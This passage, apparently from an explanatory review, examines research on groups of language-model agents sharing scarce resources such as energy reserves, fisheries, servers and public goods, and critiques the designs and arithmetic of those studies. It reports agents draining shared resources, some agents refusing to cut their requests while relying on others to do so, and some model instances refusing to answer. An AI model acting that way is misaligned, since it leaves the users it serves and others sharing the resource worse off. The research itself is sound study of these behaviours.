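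Each simulated household collects 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, including 3 kWh for uses it can switch off. Its own battery covers all but 2.75 kWh of that need, so the four households together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. They must buy any unmet need from the grid. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

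In the main experiment, the researchers varied only the speed of regrowth. At its peak, regrowth added 13.75 kWh a round (more than the households need), 11 kWh (as much as they need), or 10 or 9.17 kWh (less than they need). Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds at each speed. The agents could see the state of the reserve and the expected inflow, but not how many rounds remained.

The researchers measured damage with a "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level. It is 0 if the reserve never drops below half full and 1 if it is empty throughout. When regrowth could cover demand, the gap was 0 for GPT and Grok and never averaged more than 0.005 for Gemini. All three models overdrew the reserve when demand exceeded peak regrowth by 10%, and the gaps were much larger at 20%.

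At the highest scarcity, the groups' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. The households needed 1.2 times peak regrowth, so on average the agents asked for roughly what they needed. Requests averaged 1.04 times peak regrowth for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini. Even GPT's groups emptied the reserve in all ten runs, on average around round 20. Gemini's figure overstates the drain on the reserve, because a household can ask for that much only if it leaves its own battery partly empty, for instance by putting its daytime surplus into the reserve and asking for it back at night.

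To live within 9.17 kWh, the four households would have had to do without only about 1.8 kWh a round, or 15% of their flexible use. Once the reserve is empty, it stops regrowing, and they have to either do without all 11 kWh a round or buy what they use.

This is why the result differs from the textbook tragedy of the commons. Unlike Hardin's herdsman, a household that cares enough about later rounds gains by holding back. The computed selfish players, who put a weight of 0.95 on the next round, kept the reserve at least half full at every level of scarcity. However, the search for selfish play found only one equilibrium, and there may be a second in which everybody drains the reserve, as there is in GovSim's lake.

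### Were the agents impatient?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the groups to impatient optimisers, players who plan well but care too little about later rounds. Their evidence is that, for each model, a single weight on the next round fits the results at both levels of scarcity. Selfish players with a weight of about 0.90 produce nearly the same gaps as Grok, while weights of 0.90 to 0.91 match Gemini and weights of 0.91 to 0.92 match GPT.

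In a harder test, one of the study's own checks, the researchers sped up regrowth and raised demand so that demand again exceeded peak regrowth by 20%. A player with a fixed degree of impatience should do less damage under these conditions, because energy left in the reserve benefits the player sooner. The gap for selfish players with a weight of 0.90 fell from 0.58 to 0.19, but the language models did more damage.

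A much simpler rule fits Grok better. Under this rule, each household stores all of its surplus in its own battery, switches nothing off, and requests whatever it still lacks from the reserve, regardless of how full the reserve is. The last column below shows the results of running the study's published equations with this rule and the same opening battery charge in every condition.

| Demand compared with peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish players, weight 0.90 | "Cover your needs" rule |
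|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% above | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20% above, faster regrowth | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The rule matches Grok's reserve gap in all three conditions. It also matches Grok's early requests, which were 1.11 times peak regrowth. But Grok's agents can't have followed the rule to the end, because they bought far less from the grid than it implies. They probably began switching things off once the reserve was gone.

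An extremely impatient optimiser would also cover its needs and ignore the reserve, so Grok's results are consistent with either impatience or a lack of planning. GPT and Gemini held back more than the rule does, but no single weight fits them either. The weights that match them in the main experiment predict a gap of less than 0.2 under faster regrowth, but both had gaps of 0.63. Calling these groups impatient therefore fits their behaviour in two conditions but doesn't predict it in the third.

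The instructions may be part of the cause. Each agent was told to keep its household supplied while limiting both grid purchases and switching off. In any single round, that is close to being told to cover its needs from the reserve. The warning about heavy use didn't give a safe share, so each agent had to work it out. A useful follow-up would tell the agents that share, which is about 2.3 kWh per household at the highest scarcity. If the groups then preserved the reserve, this would suggest that they had trouble working out the limit. If they still drained it, impatience would be a more convincing explanation.

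### Does more training bring more restraint?

The evidence that the problem will fade as models improve is mixed. Larger models did better than smaller ones in GovSim, but in the energy study more reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, studied model training instead of size. Developers first train a model to continue text, producing a base model, then train it on example answers, and often train it further with human preferences or other rewards. The researchers compared these three stages in seven series of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

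In one of their games, three players share a resource and each choose a small or a large harvest. Each unit harvested earns less as the total harvest rises. In one version, players earn 3.30 points each if all three choose the small harvest and 2.70 if all three choose the large one, but a player always earns more by choosing the large harvest, whatever the others do. The resource doesn't regrow or run out, so the game resembles the farmers' well more than a fishery. Copies of one model played 200 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

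When the models could see the last 40 rounds, the base models chose restraint about 65% of the time. This fell to 31% after training on example answers and to 23% after the further training. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the trained models tended to choose the option that benefits the individual.

Training made the models respond more to the prospect of future rounds, even though the most heavily trained models showed the least restraint in actual play. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that another would probably follow. The prospect of another round raised restraint by 6 percentage points in the base models, 14 after training on examples, and 25 after the further training.

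The record of past play may help explain this. Across six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of 11 points in the most heavily trained models and 1 point in the base models. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which one player's selfish move enters the record, the others respond selfishly, and nobody starts cooperating again. If so, a test that shows agents only the last few moves may overstate their restraint.

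These results come from small models, and the seven series differed widely. The researchers followed only one series through later stages, where a further round of training raised cooperation again. A newer or more heavily trained model may therefore be either more or less restrained than its predecessor, so the tester has to rerun the simulation for each version.

### Signs of a weak simulation

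A simulation of scarcity is hard to interpret without a control in which the resource is abundant. Agents may drain a scarce resource because it is scarce, but also because the prompt is confusing or the moves are badly designed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could rule out a general tendency to drain the reserve because they also tested their agents under abundance. GovSim's standard tasks have no such condition, so a collapse in the first month could mean that the model misunderstood the task.

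Testing with only one prompt wording is another warning sign. Several models had opposite results in the lake and the house of rubbish, so a tester needs at least two stories with the same arithmetic. The energy study used only one prompt, and its results may depend on how that prompt balanced the household's comfort against the reserve.

Testing one model family is risky for a similar reason. Extra reasoning effort would have looked like a remedy to someone who tested only Gemini and useless to someone who tested only Grok. Testing only groups of identical models can also miss what happens when different models interact. Curvo and colleagues found that four DeepSeek-V3 agents could sustain the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs, and with three or more it never survived.

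GPT-4-turbo agents never let the lake collapse when they fished only with each other, but when a single GPT-4o-mini joined four of them, it collapsed after an average of 3.7 months. One large catch at the start could explain this. If the newcomer takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake recovers to only 80 tons. The newcomer then apologises and everyone agrees to take 10 tons each, which is the right amount for a full lake. But a lake of 80 tons can sustain a total catch of only 40, so taking the agreed total of 50 each month empties it in the fourth month.

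## Simulating agents that compete for fixed capacity

Agents that share a server need to spread out, since holding back doesn't save capacity for later the way it saves fish in a fishery. Each agent does best by choosing what the others avoid. This is difficult for copies of one model that read the same prompt, because they all have the same probability of making each choice.

### Why similar agents crowd together

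If 100 people each independently go to Arthur's bar with probability 0.6, attendance stays within five of its average of 60 on about three nights in four, so sharing the same probability isn't harmful in itself. Problems arise when the shared probability is wrong, or when shared information raises it on some nights and lowers it on others.

Mori and Johnson give a formula for the effect of such swings. If N agents each go with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

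Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large. The typical deviation from 60 grows from about 5 people to about 16. In a group of four, the same correlation increases the variance by 30%. A simulation with three or four agents can therefore miss a problem that would be serious in a large population.

The minority game is a simpler version of Arthur's bar. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and the players on the less crowded side win. No winning rule lasts, because once enough players adopt it, they become the majority. In their survey of earlier work, Mori and Johnson credit Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang with introducing the game in 1997 and showing that simple adaptive players can settle near capacity if their strategies are varied enough.

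Later theory explains this by crowds whose choices cancel out. Suppose 20 people go to a bar whenever a forecast predicts a quiet night, and 20 others go whenever it predicts a busy one. Then 20 people turn up every night, however bad the forecast is. This doesn't require anyone to be clever, and Mori and Johnson also cite 1999 research that linked greater computing effort by the players to poorer use of the resource.

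### Seven small models and a coin

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes a similar claim about language models. Seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. They ran on GPT-2 and other old models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose these models because devices such as cars and hospital monitors may have to run small models without a reliable connection.

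The models did not reason about the game. Each received a string of digits showing how many agents had asked for the resource in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities that the model gave to every digit at or below capacity. The sum, q, was the model's forecast that there would be room. The program then combined q with a number d, the agent's "disposition":

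chance of asking = dq + (1 − d)(1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. An agent gains a point if it requests the resource and there is room, or if it holds back and the resource overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Do dispositions adapt? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
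| 1 | Identical coin-flippers | No | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different models, all following their forecasts | No | No |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. When there was room for fewer than four agents, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. With room for four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best. The crossover came where capacity was about half the number of agents, as it also did in groups of 11 and 15. Johnson concludes that sophistication usually hurts when a resource is scarce and helps when it is plentiful. He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software.

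But the coin-flippers had information that the other agents lacked. Each asked with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, while the other agents never saw the capacity. With seven agents and room for two, each coin-flipper asks with probability 2/7. The chance that no more than two ask is

(5/7)⁷ + 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ + 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.68

so the resource overloads in about 32% of rounds. A fair coin, which needs no knowledge of the capacity, would overload it in 77%.

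| Room for | Overload, coin weighted to C/N | Overload, fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Both coins reproduce Johnson's crossover between three and four places without any intelligence. His design makes this likely. The seven dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they average one half. If all the models made the same forecast, the formula would give an average of 3.5 requests a round, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. Dispositions change later, but Johnson reports that the level 5 agents still averaged three to four requests when capacity was plentiful. With only one place, they overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the fair coin's 94%.

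The low overload at high capacity is also less impressive than it looks, because Johnson's main measure counts only overloads. Seven agents deciding by fair coin flips would send an average of 3.5 requests to a resource with room for six. They would score almost perfectly while leaving more than a third of it idle on average.

Johnson also reports that some agents win often while the system fails. Holding back counts as a win when the system is overloaded, so a hospital monitor that never sent its data could score well. With room for only one agent, those that followed their forecasts at level 5 won 84% of the time, but only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. In at least 75% of all rounds, therefore, they won by holding back and received nothing.

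The experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's title. Levels 3 to 5 use the same small models, and only the code around them changes. That code also creates the groups. When an agent's "loyalty" to its current group runs low, the code moves it to join others with a similar disposition. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form groups without this code.

Johnson found that, with 15 agents, grouping cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six and raised them by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. His explanation is that small groups limit how many agents move together. Seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group, so demand swings less than it would if all seven acted together.

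### Larger commercial models

Johnson cites his earlier study with Mori, in which agents knew both the capacity and the number of players, as evidence that larger models do even worse. In groups of four with room for two, large models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, while smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare both results with the 31.25% expected from random choice.

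That reference is demanding because it describes agents that want demand to match capacity, whereas these agents were told to maximise their own points, under the same scoring as in Johnson's game. In a selfish reference, all four agents would ask at random, each with a probability that it could not gain by changing alone. Each would ask about 65% of the time, and the resource would overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this, and the larger ones did worse.

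The gap between large and small models may not be due to size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in their personality prompts and in how they added randomness, and they give no margins of error. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. In a group of four with room for two, an overload needs at least three requests. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must therefore have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model groups of four fall into a cluster whose average contribution was 21%.

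Prompt wording made a larger difference than model size. In groups of three agents sharing a resource with room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as the 26% expected from random choice. Agents told to expect patterns to repeat overloaded it in 81% of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

Groups of contrarians reached 70%, although their prompt told them to do the opposite of what most people would do. Giving all the agents the same instruction to be different doesn't make them different from one another.

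### When asking for more always pays

Agents can also overload a resource because the rules reward each of them for asking for more. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and their work improved with more power. In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total, X, was no more than 20, the server granted every request in full. Otherwise it multiplied each request by (20/X)².

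If each agent asks for 4, each gets 4. If one of them asks for 8 instead, the total is 24 and the server cuts every request by about 31%. That agent gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Under this rule, an excess request reduces the group's total but still benefits the agent that made it. Asking for more always raises an agent's own share under these limits, so purely selfish agents would all ask for 8 and get 2 each, half of what they would get if they all asked for 4.

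Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, running each three times. One ranked the quality of the agent's own work above avoiding cuts, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The two prompts that didn't put the agent's own work first led to smaller cuts, but none eliminated them, even though the agents received a report on requests and cuts after every round. Some agents kept refusing to reduce their requests and relied on the others to do so.

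The comparison between prompts is weak because each prompt had only three short runs. The calculation is more informative because it shows that the agents' own interests conflicted with the group's. The group could have avoided every cut if all five agents had asked for 4, so identical behaviour was not the problem.

### A working server that appears to be down

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a task in which the agents would have served their own users best by spreading out. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could process six a round. When a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided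 which ones it processed, and the rejected agents could try again.

The agents could not talk to one another, and each was instructed to finish its own job. Their status report was always two rounds old, so A still appeared to be down in both rounds after it recovered. With perfect coordination, they could have finished all 16 jobs, while using only B would have let them finish eight.

The researchers first ran the task without a breakdown, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The agents could see how many requests each server had received and processed in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents started with server A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. The average job waited 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.5 under the best plan. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the average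 wait fell to 0.83 rounds.

Although the counts made agents move together, they also helped agents notice when A had recovered from a breakdown, because they could show that someone had used it successfully. In one version of the task, groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words to the instructions, explaining that A might start with no capacity, might recover once to a capacity of six, and would then keep working. They didn't say when A would recover or tell anyone to try it. They gave other groups a reminder of similar length about rules those groups already had, to check that extra text alone didn't cause any change.

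When the request counts were visible and the status report was compact, Luna missed 61% of deadlines under the original instructions, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the description of recovery. In a repeat, the rates were 63%, 55% and 8%. When the counts were hidden, the description also cut missed deadlines compared with the reminder, by 29 percentage points for Luna and 36 for Haiku.

The layout of the status report also affected how often agents chose A. To test whether agents would try A without any sign that it worked, the researchers scripted the first two rounds so that every agent used B. They then let the remaining 12 agents in each group choose freely. Without the description of recovery, agents chose A in none of 1,152 decisions. With the description and a single timestamp for both servers, they chose A about 1% of the time. An expanded report with a separate timestamp for each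 server raised this to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

Haiku's eagerness reduced the number of jobs its groups completed. In 11 of 12 groups, B went unused, and the groups completed an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round. Luna's agents were divided, and their groups averaged 7.5.

### Nine jobs and eight places

To study the last round separately, the researchers scripted the first three. One agent succeeded at A in the third round, which left nine agents with one chance each to finish. Only some groups then saw a record of that success. Among agents that had the description of recovery, seeing the record raised the share choosing A from 25% to 100% for Haiku and from 18% to 86% for Luna.

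If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Nine requests to A therefore complete six jobs and leave B idle. Seven requests to A and two to B complete eight.

When all the agents choose A, they also fail their own users. Each agent has a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job, but any one of them could switch to B and be certain to finish. At a split of seven to two, no agent gains by switching. An agent at A has an 86% chance of finishing, which would fall to 67% if it moved to B. This split, which is the best outcome, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, while the unanimous choice of A is not. That makes the problem a coordination failure, unlike the contest for computing power.

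Coin-tossing would also beat unanimity. If each agent chose A with a probability of about 0.74, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues repeated this last round with five models, using 24 groups per condition. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning and the other three with little or none.

| Model | Jobs completed without the record | Jobs completed with the record | Choices with the record |
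|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.3 | 6.0 | Nearly all A |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | All A |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.1 | 6.0 | All A |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.0 | All A, apart from four refusals to answer |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 4.9 | 68% B |

Every model completed fewer than the 7.4 jobs that agents would complete by tossing coins. Only Sol did clearly better when its agents could see the record, because almost none of them had tried A without it. Gemini did worst because its agents sent too many jobs to the smaller server, which the researchers couldn't explain. These results don't support the claim that more capable models crowd more. Sol and Opus reasoned before choosing and did no better or worse than Haiku.

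The agents did not know that only nine jobs remained, so they may have misjudged the competition. The researchers tested this by telling Luna and Haiku the number. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's use of A rose from 71% to 92% with the compact report and fell from 100% to 80% with the expanded one, so the information had no consistent effect.

The agents weren't copying one another either, since they couldn't see each other's choices. All nine had identical prompts, so each choice was like a separate draw from the same set of probabilities. The researchers checked this by estimating the probabilities from 11 groups and using them to predict how many jobs a twelfth would complete. In the conditions where choices varied, the average predictions differed from the actual averages by a mean of only 0.06 jobs.

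This makes it possible to calculate how a mixed group would behave. Any combination of Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus would still send almost every job to A, even though the models come from two companies. If three of the nine agents ran on Gemini instead, the group would complete about 7.7 jobs, because Gemini's preference for B would offset the others' preference for A. Mixing models helps only if they prefer different options, and a tester can't infer that from which companies made them.

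### Giving each agent a different number

Agents can also differ because they receive different information. Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1, labelled "private_draw", to the agents' prompts without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both sets of groups used the same prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were divided among the groups.

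| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini completed many more jobs when agents in a group had different numbers than when they shared one, although their overall use of A hardly changed. Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 with a shared number and 158 times with different numbers. But with a shared number, agents in the same group mostly made the same choice. Seventeen of Sol's 24 groups sent every job to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four. No Sol group completed all eight jobs with a shared number, while nine did with different numbers.

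An earlier test suggests how Sol used the number. Its agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. The label may have encouraged this by suggesting a lottery.

The remedy doesn't work for every model. The number had no effect on Haiku, and Luna's small gain could be due to chance. Opus refused to answer in a third of the cases where its prompt contained a number, and its groups completed only 5.7 jobs.

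Explicit rules helped some models more. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A, Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because chance decided how many agents had low numbers. Filling all eight places every time requires somebody to assign them. A looser rule, which sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose freely, raised Haiku's total from 6.0 to 7.3 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of Luna's free agents also chose B and left places at A unused.

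### When a crowd does no harm

Unanimous choices are wasteful only if the chosen server can't finish the work in time. If n jobs remain, A and B can process a and b jobs a round, and h rounds are left, then sending everything to A loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs compared with the best plan. With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, the loss is two jobs. With only six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero. Haiku matched these predictions exactly. A tester who counted every unanimous choice as a failure would therefore raise false alarms on a lightly loaded service.

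The same test showed that an accurate record of success can reduce the number of jobs completed. When the recovered server could process only three jobs, Luna's groups completed an average of 4.7 jobs without the record and 3.8 with it. The record led 91% of the agents to choose a server with room for only a third of them.

Models can also behave differently from one day to the next. In separate rounds of data collection with the same prompt and no success record, the share of Luna's agents choosing A ranged from 27% to 52%. Testers measuring a remedy therefore have to run groups with and without it at the same time, since earlier figures may no longer apply.

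## Testing whether different rules change the outcome

A group of agents may do badly because of how the agents decide or because of the rules they face. To find out which, a tester can run the same agents again with one rule changed. The new rule may also change the outcome that selfish agents would reach and the best outcome possible, so the tester has to recompute both before comparing the runs.

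### A toll at the well

If the four farmers at the well (a = 120, b = 1) are selfish, they pump for 96 hours in total and earn 2,304. They would earn the most, 3,600, by pumping for 60 hours in total, with each pumping 15. If one farmer then pumps an extra hour, the return on each of the other three's 45 hours falls by 1, so they lose 45 between them. A toll of 45 per hour charges the farmer for that loss.

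With the toll, a selfish farmer adds hours until

120 − 45 − X = x

All four farmers are alike, so X = 4x, which gives x = 15 and a total of 60 hours. For N farmers, the same reasoning gives a toll of a(N − 1)/(2N). The formula doesn't contain b, so the rule-setter doesn't need to know how fast pumping lowers the water table. But they must know what an hour would earn at an untouched well, how many farmers there are and how long each one pumps.

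The farmers may still hate the toll, because it collects 2,700 from them and leaves each with 225, down from 576. If the rule-setter returns the money in equal shares, each farmer gets back a quarter of whatever they pay, so the toll has to rise to 60 per hour to have the same effect. Every farmer then ends up with 900.

Small errors in the toll do little harm. A toll of 22.5 per hour, half the correct amount, cuts total pumping to 78 hours and raises the group's earnings from 64% of the maximum without a toll to 91%. A large error can cancel the benefit. Suppose water is worth less one season, so an hour at an untouched well earns 60 instead of 120. With the toll still at 45, the farmers pump for 12 hours when 30 would be best. Including the toll revenue, the group earns 576, the same as it would have earned that season without a toll.

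The calculation also assumes the farmers are selfish. If agents already tried to maximise the group's earnings and treated the toll as another cost to the group, they would pump for only 37.5 hours. The toll would lower their result from 100% of the best possible to 86%. So a tester should measure how agents behave without a toll before recommending one.

The comparison can then show whether the waste comes from the rules or the agents. If four agents pump about 96 hours without the toll and about 60 with it, they are responding sensibly to their incentives, and the missing toll explains the waste. If they pump 96 hours either way, a toll won't help. If they pump 110 hours without a toll, they are pumping more than selfish farmers would, which leaves their own users worse off.

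### People who can talk and people who can punish

A toll needs an authority to collect it. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people can manage without one, using laboratory experiments with three kinds of rules. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only sanction one another, repeatedly. A third set talked once and could then sanction one another. Participants in such experiments typically divide tokens between a safe private investment and a shared one whose return falls as the group puts more into it, much as at the well. Experimenters score a group by the share of the maximum surplus it captures.

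Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so the outcome predicted for selfish participants is the same with or without it. If groups earn more after talking, the participants themselves must have changed. They may understand the game better, trust one another more or feel bound by a promise. Sanctions change the payoffs and cost money, so a tester has to subtract both the fines and the cost of imposing them from the group's earnings. In laboratory games of this kind, those costs have often cancelled the gains from better behaviour unless the participants could also talk. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news release on a later experiment by Ostrom and others, also ranks communication above sanctions.

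The form of communication also matters. In a related game about contributions, groups did better after talking face to face or in a chat room, but hardly better after exchanging only proposed numbers. A tester who lets agents announce only their planned harvests may therefore see little effect and wrongly conclude that communication doesn't help.

### A default that wore off

A milder rule fills in a suggested amount and lets people change it. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested this with the same payoff formula as the well, setting a = 2.3 and b = 0.025. In groups of four, 412 people each took 1 to 30 tokens from a shared resource in each of ten rounds. The group earns the most when each person takes 11.5 tokens per round. Players who each try to maximize their own earnings would take 18.4, and if everyone takes 23, nobody earns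 anything.

For the first five rounds, some groups saw 11 already filled in and others saw 23. A control group chose from a blank menu. In the last five rounds, everyone had the blank menu. The percentages below show a group's earnings as a share of the maximum possible if each member took the average amount.

| Default in rounds 1–5 | Average take, rounds 1–5 | Share of best earnings | Average take, rounds 6–10 | Share of best earnings |
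|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.1 | 90% | 16.3 | 82% |
| None | 15.9 | 85% | 16.7 | 79% |
| 23 | 18.8 | 60% | 16.9 | 78% |

The high default did substantial harm for as long as it was in place. The low default made a clear difference only in the first two or three rounds, so a test that stopped after two rounds would have made it look like a solution. Once the researchers removed the defaults, the three groups were statistically indistinguishable. This fits the payoffs, which the defaults didn't change. People still had the same incentive to take more than 11, and they did.

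Without any default, people in the experiment took about 16 tokens, less than the 18.4 that selfish players would take. AI agents that matched the selfish outcome in a test would therefore do somewhat worse than these people did.

### Agents that may choose to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language-model agents a choice of rules. The agents contribute to a shared project instead of taking from a shared resource, but the temptation to act selfishly is similar. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The program multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among their group's members. A contributor therefore gets back only part of each token contributed, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

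At the start of each round, every agent joins a group with sanctions or a group without them. Members of the group with sanctions can spend up to 20 additional tokens on one another. Each token spent either gives the recipient one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment. The paper describes these 20 tokens as reserved for that group, but the reported earnings are possible only if every agent received them. An agent therefore earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

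| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and 93% of them were in the group with sanctions by the end. They punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

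Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length, such as o1-mini and o3-mini, are worse at cooperating. Their data on contributions support this, but earnings did not always follow contributions. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini, yet its agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. Those contributions should have raised their earnings to about 47.5 tokens, but punishment more than wiped out that gain, because each token spent on it costs the group four. GPT-4o never punished anyone and earned the most, although it contributed less than Llama. A tester who scored these groups by contributions alone would therefore misjudge several of them.

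The o3-mini result at high effort comes from a single run. A larger problem is that the agents chose their own group, so the models that joined the group with sanctions may have been the ones that would have contributed anyway. To find out whether sanctions work, a tester would have to assign copies of the same model to groups with and without sanctions.

### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* makes that kind of comparison with a different rule. Eight models played a version of GovSim's lake with and without the power to make laws, in five matched runs per model. Every agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good when its catch and savings no longer cover that. In the version with laws, the agents talk after each harvest and may propose laws, written as short programs, that limit catches, move savings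 between agents or expel a member. They see the result of a trial run, and a law takes effect if a majority votes for it.

Five agents need 35 units a round. When the lake could supply 50, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with lawmaking. However, only 15 pairs of runs differed, 12 in favour of lawmaking and 3 against, and chance could explain the gain after correction for the study's six comparisons. When the lake could supply only 32.5 units, the share was 5% with or without laws. At 28 units, it was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

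A full lake yielding 28 units can feed exactly four agents, so expelling one would have been enough if the others had kept the lake in good condition. The study counts such a run as a success because its measure is survival without starvation, even if not every agent survives. The agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 17% of the 2,171 proposals came with a trial run that specified an agent to expel, and 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

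The agents kept voting down expulsions, but that only partly explains why runs failed. Of the 118 proposals that named agents to expel from the poorest lake, 91 would have removed two or more at once. Some of these larger expulsions may have been needed because the lake was already overfished, but others probably went too far. Even when one agent could pass laws alone, and every expulsion it proposed went through, only 15% of runs succeeded.

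Two other changes, one to the agents and one to their situation, each raised success to 27.5%. When the models reasoned at greater length, all eleven successful runs involved expelling members. When the group started with a shared reserve of 100 units, ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five agents. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for the whole game, but the agents still had to pass a law to share it out. The success rate alone does not show how many agents lost their place.

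Support for a law depended heavily on how the ballot described it. The researcher took one law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on it again with small edits. When the preview named an agent who would leave at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would come in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so the difference wasn't simply due to voters overlooking it. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap. The wording and layout of a ballot are therefore among the rules a tester should vary, even when the law itself stays the same.

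### One agent with more power

Rules can also make a well-behaved group fail. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent may take up to $30 a round, and whatever is left doubles, up to $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar the group leaves in the pool.

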